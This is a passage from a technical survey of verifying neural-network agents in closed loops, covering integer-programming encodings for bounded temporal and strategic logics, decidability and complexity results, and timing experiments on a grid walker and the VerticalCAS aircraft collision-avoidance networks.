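which needs ten. Its negation, EX (unsafe ∨ EX (unsafe ∨ … )), describes one path that can stop at the first unsafe state.

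### Rules for coalitions

For bounded ATL, Akintunde and colleagues separate the coalition's choices from everyone else's in each transition. Suppose the coalition Γ has A possible combinations of actions, and everyone else (including the environment) has B. Let Cᵢⱼ(x, y) mean that y follows x when Γ plays its i-th combination and the others play their j-th.

For ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X φ, one choice by Γ has to work against every response:

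- There are A switches δᵢ, which add up to 1.
- There are B new states yⱼ, one for each combination the others can play.
- For every i and j, (δᵢ = 1) ⇒ Cᵢⱼ(x, yⱼ).
- The constraints for φ apply to every yⱼ.

For ⟦Γ⟧X φ, every choice by Γ has to leave the others some suitable response:

- There are A new states yᵢ, one for each combination Γ can play.
- For each i there are B switches δᵢⱼ, which add up to 1.
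- For every i and j, (δᵢⱼ = 1) ⇒ Cᵢⱼ(x, yᵢ).
- The constraints for φ apply to every yᵢ.

In the first rule, the solver must pick one i for all j. In the second, it can pick a different j for each i. This is the difference between "there is an a such that for every b" and "for every b there is an a" from the example with two pilots and one choice each.

Correctness follows by the same kind of induction. It relies on k-step ability being nested one-step ability in this logic, so the solver can choose again in each new state.

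The controller in the small example shows the first rule's counterpart at work. The negation of ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩X² safe is ⟦controller⟧X² unsafe. Assume that the controller's percept is always the current output of the network, including at the start. The controller has two actions and nobody else has a choice, so A = 2 and B = 1. The switches for the others' response are always 1, and we can omit them. The program is then:

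- 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.9
- a = ReLU(2x − 1), y₊ = x + a, y₋ = x − a
- a₊ = ReLU(2y₊ − 1), w₊₊ = y₊ + a₊, w₊₋ = y₊ − a₊
- a₋ = ReLU(2y₋ − 1), w₋₊ = y₋ + a₋, w₋₋ = y₋ − a₋
- w₊₊, w₊₋, w₋₊ and w₋₋ are all at least 1.8.

Each ReLU stands for its four constraints and a switch. The program has no solution because w₋₋ ≤ y₋ ≤ x ≤ 0.9, so the controller has a strategy.

This check needed three copies of the network, one for x and one for each value of y, while AX² safe needed two. For ten steps, the two checks would need 1,023 and 10 copies. For the same system, checking whether the controller *can* keep the state safe therefore takes far more computation than checking whether every path is safe.

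When both sides have choices, the tree branches only on the actions the solver can't choose. In the two-aircraft model, each pilot has two actions, so each state has four successors. The negation of ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe is ⟦own⟧X^k unsafe. Its program branches on the ownship's two actions and uses switches for the intruder's response. Over five steps, this adds 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 states, whereas branching on both pilots' actions would add 1,364. The program still includes copies of both aircraft's networks for each of the 62 states, and each network has seven hidden layers of 45 units.

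Adding agents enlarges the encoding of even a single step, because the number of joint actions is the product of the agents' action counts. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and the rules contain a set of transition constraints for each one.

### Many small programs instead of one

In the compositional encoding, Akintunde and colleagues write a separate program for each way an "or" could be true, instead of leaving the choice to the solver as the monolithic encoding does. EX φ produces a group of programs for each successor, and φ ∨ ψ produces the programs for φ together with those for ψ. For φ ∧ ψ and AX φ, the encoding combines the programs for the parts in every possible way. The formula is true in some initial state if and only if at least one of the resulting programs has a solution there. Akintunde and colleagues prove this in the same way as for the monolithic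 encoding.

In the example, checking AX² safe produces four programs, one for each sequence of signs. Each program fixes which successor y is, so its bounds don't have to cover the other one:

| Signs | Bounds on y | Bounds on w | Can w reach 1.8? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plus, plus | 0 to 1.7 | 0 to 4.1 | Perhaps |
| plus, minus | 0 to 1.7 | −2.4 to 1.7 | No |
| minus, plus | −0.8 to 0.9 | −0.8 to 1.7 | No |
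| minus, minus | −0.8 to 0.9 | −1.6 to 0.9 | No |

The bounds alone eliminate three of the programs. Only the first goes to the solver, which finds the violation.

The tighter bounds matter more than the smaller size. For VerticalCAS at six steps, the largest compositional program has 17,933 variables and the monolithic one has 17,951. The 18 extra variables are the three switches per step that the fixed path makes unnecessary.

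Imperial College London distributes VENMAS (originally NANESVerify), the tool that implements both encodings. In compositional mode, it queues the programs for several worker processes, eight by default, and stops as soon as one finds a solution, since a single counterexample shows that the formula fails. To confirm that the formula holds, it has to show that none of the programs has a solution.

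The definition as written requires the tool to generate all the programs before the workers can start, and to keep them in memory. For the journal version, Akintunde and colleagues changed the tool to follow one path to the end, add its program to the queue and go on to the next. A violation on an early path can therefore end the search before the tool has generated most of the programs. The tool also discards a program as soon as the bounds contradict the formula. For example, if h is between −116 and −112, the ownship can't be within 100 feet of the intruder. However, this version handles only formulas whose negation contains no AX, which include bounded safety but not, for instance, the claim that some path reaches a goal.

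Even in compositional mode, the solver handles one kind of "or", the kind between plain inequalities. "The walker is in hole 3 or hole 7" therefore needs only one switch and doesn't double the number of programs.

Neither parallel workers nor early stopping removes the exponential growth. With three successors per state, AX^k safe produces up to 3^k programs, which is 729 for six steps and 59,049 for ten. Eight workers can speed up the search at most eightfold, but two more steps multiply the number of programs by nine.

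For strategic formulas the number of programs grows much faster, because each program has to fix a response to everything the other side might do. For the negation of ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe in the two-aircraft model, a one-step program specifies the intruder's response to each of the ownship's two actions, so there are four programs. Two steps require six responses, which gives 2⁶ = 64 programs. Three steps give 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and four give 2³⁰, more than a billion. For ⟦int⟧X^k safe, the numbers for one to four steps are 2, 8, 128 and 32,768. The monolithic program for the same formulas only roughly doubles in size with each step.

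Even so, the monolithic encoding is not always better. A single large program may take the solver longer than many small ones, especially if its bounds are loose, and the compositional search may find a violation early if there is one. Akintunde and colleagues leave open which encoding is better in general, because it is hard to predict how difficult a given MILP will be. They suggest developing heuristics to choose between the two for each problem.

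## What can be decided, and at what cost

Both encodings need a horizon, because without one the program would be infinite. Akintunde and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that no algorithm, whether or not it uses integer programming, can decide in every case whether a neural agent-environment system eventually reaches a given set of states, even if the environment is deterministic and there is only one starting state. With a horizon the problem becomes decidable, but how hard it is to solve depends heavily on the formula.

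### A Turing machine inside the loop

The proof turns any Turing machine into a neural agent-environment system. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head over one cell, and an internal state from a finite list. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed table determines which symbol to write there, which internal state to enter, and whether to move the head one cell left or right.

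Let the tape symbols be 0, 1 and 2, with 0 for a blank cell. Akintunde and colleagues store the machine's whole situation in four numbers, (q, L, σ, R). Here q is the number of the internal state and σ is the symbol under the head. The decimal digits of L are the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first, and those of R are the symbols to the right. If the tape reads 2 1 1 2 0 1, the head is over the third cell and the internal state is 3, the system's state is

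(3, 0.12, 1, 0.201).

Suppose the table tells a machine in state 3 that reads a 1 to write a 2, move right and enter state 5. The new 2 is now the nearest symbol on the left, so it goes in front of the digits of L. The first digit of R moves under the head:

L′ = (2 + 0.12)/10 = 0.212

σ′ = the whole part of 10R = the whole part of 2.01 = 2

R′ = 2.01 − 2 = 0.01.

The new state (5, 0.212, 2, 0.01) correctly describes the tape 2 1 2 2 0 1 with the head over the fourth cell. A move to the left works the same way with L and R swapped.

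If the halting state has the highest number, n, the machine halts exactly when the system satisfies AF (q > n − 1), which means that on every path, q eventually exceeds n − 1. An algorithm that could check all such formulas would therefore solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given Turing machine halts), which no algorithm can do.

In this version, the environment does all the computing and the agent's network outputs a constant. Akintunde and colleagues also give a version in which the network computes the whole move and the environment only adopts the agent's action as its next state. The construction therefore works whether the environment or the network does the computing.

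This result holds even for a single agent that sees the entire state and remembers nothing, because the digits of two real numbers serve as unlimited memory. By contrast, the undecidability of ATL for agents with perfect recall depends on their limited information.

Checking horizons 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually show that the machine halts if it does, but otherwise the search never ends. For a finite system, bounded model checking becomes conclusive once the horizon passes a certain threshold. No program can compute such a threshold for every neural agent-environment system, because checking up to it would solve the halting problem.

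### Reading a digit with ReLUs

Every operation in the example is linear except taking the whole part of a number. That function jumps at 1 and at 2. Hosseini and colleagues call this step of the proof incorrect because a ReLU network is a finite combination of continuous functions and so cannot produce a jump.

They are right about the network as the 2021 paper describes it, which is supposed to return the whole part of every number from 0 up to 3. But the simulation doesn't need every number. The tape contains only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so x = 10R always lies between 0 and 0.222…, between 1 and 1.222…, or between 2 and 2.222…. A continuous function can equal 0 on the first range, 1 on the second and 2 on the third, and its values in the gaps don't matter. Akintunde and colleagues start with the unit y₁ = ReLU(3x − 4), and one way to complete the network is

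y₂ = ReLU(3x − 1)

z₁ = ReLU(1 − y₁), z₂ = ReLU(1 − y₂)

digit = 2 − z₁ − z₂.

For x = 2.01, both z₁ and z₂ are 0 and the digit is 2. For x = 1.2, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the digit is 1. For x = 1.5 the network outputs 1.5, which is wrong, but only a tape with a 5 on it would produce that input, so the error does not invalidate the theorem.

Hosseini and colleagues also derive undecidability for agents with recurrent networks from earlier results that such networks can simulate Turing machines. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves undecidability for ReLU networks with whole-number weights, a trivial environment and a single starting state. The result holds even for networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and for networks with a single hidden layer if the number of inputs and outputs isn't fixed. Restricting the verifier to shallow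 networks therefore doesn't make the unbounded problem decidable.

### Real computers have finite precision

The simulation needs one decimal digit per tape cell. A standard double-precision number holds about 16 decimal digits, so on a real computer the tape would be limited to about 16 cells on either side of the head. With finite precision there are only finitely many states, so a deterministic system must eventually repeat one. Reachability is then decidable in principle, because one can follow each path until it repeats a state.

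In practice there are usually too many states to visit one by one. If a pendulum's state consists of two 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ states, and a computer that visited a billion per second would take almost 600 years. For the three real numbers in the VerticalCAS state, also stored in 32 bits each, it would take about 2.5 trillion years.

Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) study the rounded problem in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*. They apply a continuous piecewise linear function repeatedly, rounding every coordinate down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ after each step. For two or more coordinates, deciding whether some path reaches a target region is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class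 can be translated into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

The problem is in PSPACE because a search does not need to store all the states, and one rounded state takes few bits to write down. The hardness proof again uses a Turing machine, but with a tape short enough for its digits to fit within the precision. Rounding therefore makes an undecidable problem decidable, though still very hard. Bazille and colleagues did not know the complexity of a variant in which each step may be off by up to 2⁻ⁿ in any direction, which is arguably a better model of a physical system than rounding down.

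### Safety within a horizon

When the number of time steps is bounded, real numbers no longer make the problem undecidable. The easiest case is bounded safety for one agent, AG^k safe, which Akintunde and colleagues show to be coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have proofs of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

Here the proof of a "no" is a starting state and a path to an unsafe state, which anyone can check by running the system. The only worry is that the starting state might have so many digits that it would take too long to write down. The integer program rules this out. For bounded safety its size is polynomial, and a feasible program always has a solution of polynomial size. (This treats a longer horizon as a longer input, as if each X^k were written out as k nested X's. Bazille and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly, and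 leave open what happens if the horizon is written in ordinary digits.)

Bounded safety is coNP-hard even for k = 1, because it then includes deciding whether any input to a network leads to a bad output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) attributes all the difficulty to guessing which linear piece of each ReLU applies, since the remaining linear program can be solved in polynomial time.

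A longer horizon can make the problem hard even if the state has only two components. Bazille and colleagues show this with the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete: given a list of whole numbers such as 3, 5 and 6, do some of them add up to a target such as 9? The first component stores a step counter and a running sum. The second stores the choices as digits in base 5, with 4 for "take" and 1 for "leave", so "take 3, leave 5, take 6" is 0.414. Each step reads one digit, erases it and adds the number if the digit is a 4. Leaving out the counter, the path is

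(0, 0.414) → (3, 0.014) → (3, 0.004) → (9, 0).

Some starting state leads to a sum of 9 exactly when a suitable subset exists. Most points in the starting region don't encode any list of choices, and much of the proof shows that those points can't reach the target unless a point that encodes a solution does too.

### When "some path" and "every path" alternate

Bounded CTL formulas can mix E and A, and this makes verification PSPACE-hard. Akintunde and colleagues prove it with quantified Boolean formulas, in which every true-or-false variable has a "for all" (∀) or a "there exists" (∃). An example is

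∀x ∃y: (x or y) and (not x or not y).

The two clauses after the colon are both true exactly when x and y have different values. The formula is true because y can be chosen after x. It would be false if the quantifiers were in the order ∃y ∀x, as in the example with two pilots and one choice each. Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

To translate the example, let the state consist of x, y and a score, all of which start at −1 for "not set yet". The network finds the first unset variable and selects it. The environment then has two possible responses, which set the variable to 0 or to 1. When no unset variable is left, the network counts the clauses that are true, and the environment stores the count as the score. After three steps there are four possible outcomes:

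| x | y | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The quantified formula is true exactly when the system satisfies AX EX AX (score > 1.5). ReLUs can count the satisfied clauses. For example, the first clause contributes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) to the score.

With 100 variables the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, yet the network and the formula are only moderately larger than in the example. The hardness comes from the alternation between AX and EX. Continuous ranges of altitudes or angles do not contribute to it, since the system has a single starting state. One bad path refutes a safety claim, but refuting AX EX AX φ requires finding a first step after which every possible second step can be followed by a third that violates φ. With more alternations, a refutation is a tree with exponentially many branches.

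The upper bound comes from the monolithic program, which can grow exponentially with the horizon if the negated formula contains AX. A solution to the program proves that the specification fails. Once the switches have values, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in time polynomial in its size and so at most exponential in the size of the original input. The problem is therefore in coNEXPTIME, the class in which "no" answers have proofs of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Every problem in PSPACE is also in coNEXPTIME, so a gap remains between the two bounds.

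### Coalitions and many agents

In the 2020 paper on strategic abilities, Akintunde and colleagues prove the same two bounds for bounded ATL. The lower bound carries over because CTL's operators are special cases of ATL's. In the upper-bound proof, one step of ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X involves two quantifiers, whereas a step in CTL involves one. With K agents and at most b actions for each agent and the environment, the program can contain on the order of b^((K+1)k) copies of the system. This exponential is larger than the one for a single agent, but the problem remains in coNEXPTIME.

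The result depends on the assumption that coalitions are fully informed. The Δ₂P result for uniform strategies gives the complexity relative to the size of a list of all the states. But n true-or-false variables can describe 2ⁿ states, and model checkers usually receive the short description. (A neural interpreted system is also a short description, since nobody lists its states.) He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, studied uniform memoryless strategies in finite systems. Relative to the size of the short description, model checking ATL with uniform strategies is complete for P^NEXP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with instant answers to NEXPTIME questions. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of coNEXPTIME in which the "yes" answers, rather than the "no" answers, have the proofs.

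A logic with only one-step abilities is already P^NEXP-complete if a strategy must succeed from every state that the coalition's members consider possible. One member may be unable to tell apart many states in which another member sees different things, so even a one-step plan may have to specify an exponential number of actions. He and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for fully informed agents, the one-step logic is PSPACE-complete over short descriptions. Its formulas can be nested, as in bounded ATL. Finite systems therefore have no gap like the one between PSPACE and coNEXPTIME.

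Akintunde and colleagues don't obtain the coNP bound for safety when the number of agents isn't fixed. The monolithic program lists every joint action, so even the program for one step is exponentially large in the number of agents. A feasible program has a solution whose size is polynomial in that of the program, but when the program is this large, that guarantee no longer gives a short proof.

### How many digits does a violating state need?

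Given a starting state with a moderate number of digits, a depth-first search can check whether it violates a formula in polynomial memory, because the search stores only one branch at a time. The states along that branch also stay manageable. Bazille and colleagues show that repeatedly applying a piecewise linear function lengthens the numbers in the resulting formula only in proportion to the number of steps.

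The difficulty is that the only violating states might have exponentially many digits. In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues left open whether considering starting states of polynomial size is enough. They point out that if it is, verification against bounded ATL is PSPACE-complete and bounded safety is coNP-complete for any number of agents. Their 2021 paper on the one-agent model still gives coNEXPTIME as the upper bound for bounded CTL.

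Verifying safety is probably in coNP. A violation is a single path, which can be described by one action per agent per step. For 30 agents over ten steps, that is 300 actions, plus ten for the environment. The integer program for this path doesn't need to list the other joint actions, so its size is polynomial, and it has a solution of polynomial size that certifies the violation.

A bound that Bazille and colleagues take from Koiran seems to supply what is missing for formulas with alternation. If a system of linear inequalities in d unknowns has a solution, it has one whose length is bounded in terms of d and the size of the coefficients, regardless of the number of inequalities. With one unknown, the solutions to any number of conditions such as x ≥ 1/3 and x ≤ 5/8 form an interval, and a single condition determines each endpoint. Similarly, with d unknowns, d of the inequalities determine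 a corner of the solution set.

Any violating starting state determines, for every branch of the tree, which piece of each ReLU applies and which inequalities in the negated formula are true. The starting states that give the same pieces and truth values are the solutions of a system of linear inequalities. The system may have exponentially many inequalities, but its only unknowns are the components of the starting state, and its coefficients have polynomial length. By Koiran's bound, some solution has polynomial length, and it also violates the formula. A nondeterministic algorithm could guess this state and run the depth-first search from it, which would put the problem in PSPACE.

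This is a sketch, not a published theorem. It assumes that the starting states form a region described by inequalities over real numbers, such as a box. Strict inequalities, such as those that arise at a tie between two advisories, would need extra care. Even if the sketch is right, it doesn't give a fast procedure, because an algorithm that uses little memory can still take exponential time.

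## Experiments: how far ahead and how large a network

Akintunde and colleagues timed VENMAS on the walker on ice, one aircraft with VerticalCAS, and two aircraft that both have it. They used a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-7700K processor and 16 GB of memory, and limited each run to one hour.

| | Walker on ice | One aircraft | Two aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden layers in each network | 2 of 32 units | 5 of 20 units | 7 of 45 units |
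| Weights in each network | 1,440 | 1,840 | 12,735 |
| Number of networks | 1 | 9 | 9 per aircraft |
| Successors of a state | up to 3 | up to 3 | up to 4 |
| Starting states in one run | a single tile | a 4-foot range of altitude gaps | a 4-foot range of altitude gaps |
| Longest horizon tried | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The starting sets are small. In the aircraft experiments, each run covers infinitely many starting states, but they differ only in the altitude gap, since the climb rates and τ are fixed. The model allows gaps from −3,000 to 3,000 feet, so covering them all for one climb rate and one τ would take 1,500 such runs. A run could also cover a range of climb rates, but the bounds would then be looser from the first step.

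### The walker on ice

Akintunde and colleagues trained the walker's network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. They then checked whether every path avoids the holes for k steps. It does, for every k up to 10. The times in seconds were:

| Steps | Compositional | Monolithic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.41 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 241 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 915 |
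| 8 | 10.3 | 3,476 |
| 9 | 32.5 | over 3,600 |
| 10 | 111 | over 3,600 |

The compositional run never needed the solver, because the walker starts on a known tile and the bounds then give its exact tile at every step of each path. That tile is never a hole. In effect, the tool followed all 59,049 ten-step paths at about two milliseconds each. The run with parallel workers took 113 seconds, which was no improvement, since the workers had no programs to solve. The monolithic encoding was slower because its shared bounds were loose.

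This system is so small that the check at k = 7 is enough to determine whether the walker can ever reach a hole. A shortest route to a hole would visit no tile twice, and only seven tiles have no hole, so the route would take at most seven steps. An ordinary model checker could get the same answer by evaluating the network once on each of those seven tiles. Akintunde and colleagues describe the experiment as a validation of the tool, which seems right.

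At each of the four tiles next to a hole, moving directly away from the hole is the only choice that rules out sliding into it. The result shows that the network learned to make that choice at every such tile the walker can reach.

The second property, that every path avoids the holes and is at the goal at exactly step k, failed for every k. The compositional search found a counterexample in less than half a second each time, and the monolithic search took up to 31 seconds. Every policy would fail this property, so the failure is no evidence against the network. The starting tile is a corner, so two of the four directions lead off the grid. Whichever direction the walker chooses, it may move in any of three directions, at least one of which leads off the grid. If a walker that slides into the edge stays put, it can stay at the start indefinitely.

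### One aircraft

In the VerticalCAS experiments, the ownship again starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, and the property checked is that every path is safe at step k. Akintunde and colleagues tested twelve initial climb rates, from −19.5 to −43.5 ft/s.

From −19.5 ft/s, the ownship is safe at all ten steps. From steeper descents it enters the zone and later leaves it. We can predict roughly when from the dynamics. If the advisory stays at CL1500 and the pilot always gives the weakest response, the altitude gap after k seconds is

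h = −129 − kḣ₀ − 4.025k²,

where ḣ₀ is the initial climb rate. For −28.5 ft/s, this is above −100 for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5. That agrees with the 2020 conference paper, in which Akintunde and colleagues report four time steps in the unsafe region at this climb rate.

The times for k = 10, in seconds, vary enormously with the starting climb rate:

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Monolithic | Compositional, one worker | Compositional, parallel |
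| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −19.5 | 0.48 | 170 | 172 |
| −28.5 | 1.95 | 169 | 172 |
| −34.5 | 0.26 | 170 | 173 |
| −37.5 | 2.66 | 179 | 181 |
| −39.0 | 68 | 987 | 563 |
| −39.5 | 1,302 | 1,855 | 1,109 |
| −40.0 | 1,761 | 3,184 | 2,167 |
| −40.5 | 1,552 | over 3,600 | 3,435 |
| −43.5 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

In the easy cases, the monolithic encoding is much faster. The bounds stay tight for all ten steps, so the solver has little to search. The compositional encoding must still go through 59,049 paths, even though the bounds let it discard all of them, and this takes about 170 seconds regardless of the climb rate. Each further step at least triples that time, so 13 steps would take more than an hour even if none of the programs were hard to solve.

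The compositional encoding is fast when one of the first paths it tries contains a violation. From −37.5 ft/s, it took 0.45 seconds for k = 8 and 48 seconds for k = 9. According to the formula above, the ownship is in the zone after eight seconds and out of it after nine, so in the second case the tool had to rule out every path.

Akintunde and colleagues suggest that the last five rows are so much harder because their starting states probably lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe ones, and because the uncertainty loosens the bounds. Closeness to the danger zone can't be the whole explanation. From −22.5 ft/s, the weakest response leaves the ownship only about an inch outside the zone after two seconds, yet the monolithic check for k = 2 took a tenth of a second.

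Uncertainty about the advisory may be a better explanation. As long as the bounds allow only one advisory, the program needs only one network per step, and the bounds on the pilot's acceleration are tight. If the scores of two advisories are close, the program has to allow for both, which widens the range of accelerations and so the range of states the next network has to handle.

The times for k = 9 fit this. From −40 ft/s, the formula for a steady CL1500 puts the ownship about five feet inside the zone after nine seconds, on what is probably the first path the tool tries. But the search with one worker took 464 seconds, compared with half a second from −40.5 ft/s. The advisory seems not to have stayed at CL1500 on that path, although the published times can't confirm this.

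A longer horizon doesn't always take longer to check. From −39 ft/s, the monolithic check took 228 seconds for k = 9 but only 68 seconds for k = 10.

### The same problem a year earlier

The 2020 conference paper had reached the opposite conclusion about the two encodings. It used a slightly slower processor, an older version of Gurobi and a limit of two hours, but the networks, the starting states and the property were the same. From −19.5 ft/s, where the property holds, the times in seconds were:

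| Steps | Monolithic, 2020 | Monolithic, 2021 | Compositional (parallel), 2020 | Compositional (parallel), 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 23.3 | 0.12 | 10.7 | 0.15 |
| 4 | over 7,200 | 0.14 | 39.6 | 0.27 |
| 6 | over 7,200 | 0.18 | 797 | 1.67 |

The monolithic check for four steps became at least 50,000 times faster, too large a gain to come from a newer computer. Akintunde and colleagues attribute it to a more efficient encoding of the aircraft scenario. The later version computes tighter bounds and leaves out the networks that those bounds rule out. The sizes of the 2020 programs suggest that they included all nine networks at every step, even the first, where one would have been enough.

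An encoding that timed out at four steps could handle ten a year later on the same system, so timeouts in these experiments are poor evidence of what the method can't do. But the fast results depend on a careful encoding of this particular scenario, and a new system might need similar work.

### Two aircraft

For two aircraft, Akintunde and colleagues checked ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe and ⟦int⟧X^k safe from each of the four initial altitude gaps. For the first formula, the monolithic encoding took the following times, in seconds:

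| Steps | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 9.6 | 9.2 |

The times for the second formula are almost the same, except that the three-step check from −30 feet took 907 seconds. The compositional encoding never got past three steps for either formula.

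The one-step results don't test the networks, because the initial advisory is fixed and the networks can't affect the altitude gap until the second step.

The compositional times closely follow the number of programs. From 50 feet, two steps took 42 seconds for the first formula, which has 64 programs, and 5.7 seconds for the second, which has 8, or about 0.7 seconds per program in both cases. Three steps of the second formula took 214 seconds for 128 programs, or about 1.7 seconds per program. At that rate, the first formula's 16,384 programs at three steps would take more than seven hours.

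Akintunde and colleagues attribute the differences between starting heights to the verdicts. They believe the monolithic encoding was faster at 50 and 90 feet because it had to show only one program infeasible instead of many. At −30 and 10 feet, the compositional search could stop as soon as it found a feasible program. For three steps from −30 feet, the compositional search took 59 seconds with one worker and 104 with several, compared with 303 for the monolithic encoding. But this doesn't explain every case, since from 10 feet the compositional search for the first formula timed out at three steps, while the monolithic one finished in 994 seconds.

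There is a more serious problem with this explanation. If all the programs for 50 feet and two steps are infeasible, then the ownship has a strategy to be more than 100 feet from the intruder after two seconds. The published dynamics rule this out. The starting range includes a gap of 48 feet, which grows by 10 feet per second if the pilots accelerate equally. Both have the same advisory at the start, so the intruder can copy the ownship's first acceleration. In the second second, accelerations of at most 11.7 ft/s² can add at most 11.7 feet. The ownship can therefore guarantee no more than

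48 + 20 + 11.7 = 79.7 feet.

The time per program suggests that the solver worked through all 64 programs without finding a solution, as the authors' explanation implies. The model in the tool therefore probably differs from the printed one, perhaps in the initial climb rates or their units. This doesn't affect the correctness proofs, and the times still show how hard programs of this size were to solve. But the verdicts are weak evidence about what pilots with VerticalCAS can do.

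### How many ReLU units?

The published encoding rules give every possible transition its own copy of the networks. For one aircraft, this means three copies of a 100-unit network per step, or 3,000 units for ten steps. For two aircraft, each state has four possible transitions, and the program for a strategic formula branches into two new states at each step. Three steps therefore involve

4 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 28 transitions,

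each with two networks of 315 units, for a total of 17,640 units. Five steps involve 124 transitions and 78,120 units. These counts assume that the previous advisory is known, so that each aircraft needs only one of its nine networks, and they include units that the bounds later fix as on or off. An implementation can also share copies between transitions. For one aircraft, the advisory doesn't depend on the pilot's response, so 1,000 units would be enough for ten steps.

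| Monolithic check | Units by the published rules | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, 9 steps | 1,728 | over an hour |
| One aircraft, 10 steps | 3,000 | 0.26 seconds to over an hour |
| Two aircraft, 3 steps | 17,640 | 0.7 seconds to 17 minutes |
| Two aircraft, 5 steps | 78,120 | about 10 seconds, or over an hour |

The number of units is a bad predictor of the time. The smallest program in the table timed out, while the largest took ten seconds from two of the four starting heights. The number of units that could be either on or off given the bounds matters more, since the solver has to search only over those. Akintunde and colleagues don't report this number, although it would probably explain much of the variation.

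Strategic questions make the programs larger. Checking that the two aircraft are safe on all paths at step 5 needs a single chain with four possible transitions per step, for a total of 20 transitions and 12,600 units. Checking that the ownship has a strategy takes about six times as many, and the ratio grows with the horizon.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of network size. The three systems have networks of 64, 100 and 315 hidden units, but they also differ in their environments, starting sets and properties. Finding out how large a network the method can handle would require training networks of several sizes for the same task and checking the same formula on each. The published results show only that 315 hidden units can be manageable for five steps when the bounds are tight, and that 64 can be too many for nine steps when the bounds are loose.

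Akintunde and colleagues conclude their two-aircraft paper by describing scalability as the main challenge. They attribute the difficulty to the number of non-linearities, which grows rapidly with the number of steps, and to the heavy branching of strategic models.

### What rounding does to completeness

The correctness theorems assume exact arithmetic, but the tool uses double precision and Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Akintunde and colleagues left any further numerical issues to the solver.

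A wrong "holds" verdict is more serious than a false alarm because it is harder to detect. When the tool reports a violation, it outputs a starting state and a path, so anyone can run the networks from that state to check whether the violation is real. For a strategic formula, they would have to replay a tree of choices. A "holds" verdict comes with no path to replay, and it could be wrong if rounding made a bound slightly too tight or if Gurobi wrongly concluded that a program had no solution. When the tool discards every compositional program by its bounds, as it did for the walker, the verdict doesn't depend on Gurobi, but it does depend on the tool's own floating-point arithmetic.

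The solver's tolerance of a millionth of a foot is too small to matter to a pilot, but errors can grow from step to step. The two papers' altitude gaps after three seconds differ by 0.006 feet, or 6,000 times the tolerance, which gives a rough idea of the scale, though the difference may come from a rounded constant instead of the solver. It doesn't affect the verdict at three seconds because both values are more than two feet inside the zone. After two seconds, however, the ownship is only 0.1 feet outside the zone, and an error 17 times as large would change the verdict.

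In practice, "complete" means that the tool should find any violation that is large compared with its numerical error. Nobody has computed a bound on that error for these experiments. A cautious user could enlarge the danger zone by a foot and check again. If the tool still reports "holds", the result for the original zone has a wide margin for rounding error.

### Why verifiers for single networks can handle more

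Tools that check one evaluation of a network compete every year in VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), says the competition aims to compare the tools' scalability and speed objectively. Earlier rounds included image classifiers with millions of weights, while each network in the two-aircraft system has fewer than 13,000.

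These sizes don't carry over to a loop. A typical question about an image classifier is whether a tiny change to one image can change the label. The inputs lie in a very small region, so the bounds fix most of the ReLUs as active or inactive before any search begins. In a loop, only the first copy of the network has such a small input region. The second copy's input region has to cover everything the first step could lead to, and so on for later copies.

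Approximation errors also matter more in a loop. For a single evaluation, a tool can overestimate the range of outputs and still prove the property, as long as the overestimate contains no bad outputs. In a loop, the overestimate can grow with every step, especially once it includes states with a different advisory.

Still, the newer verifiers could replace Gurobi for the individual compositional programs and might solve each one much faster. Each program fixes all the choices, so every later state is a function of the starting state alone. Solving the program then means checking whether some input in a given region leads to outputs in a given set. These tools do that kind of check, although they would need some way to handle the jumps between advisories. But they wouldn't reduce the number of programs, and there are more than a billion for ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X⁴ safe in the two-aircraft system.

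## Agents with memory, unlimited time and any number of agents

The 2020 encodings need a fixed horizon, a known number of agents, and networks with no memory of their own (though a perception network may take its previous percept as an input). Other papers remove these restrictions, but all those that deal with neural networks check only temporal formulas, which can't express what a coalition is able to do.

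### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. If xₜ is the observation at step t, the new hidden state is

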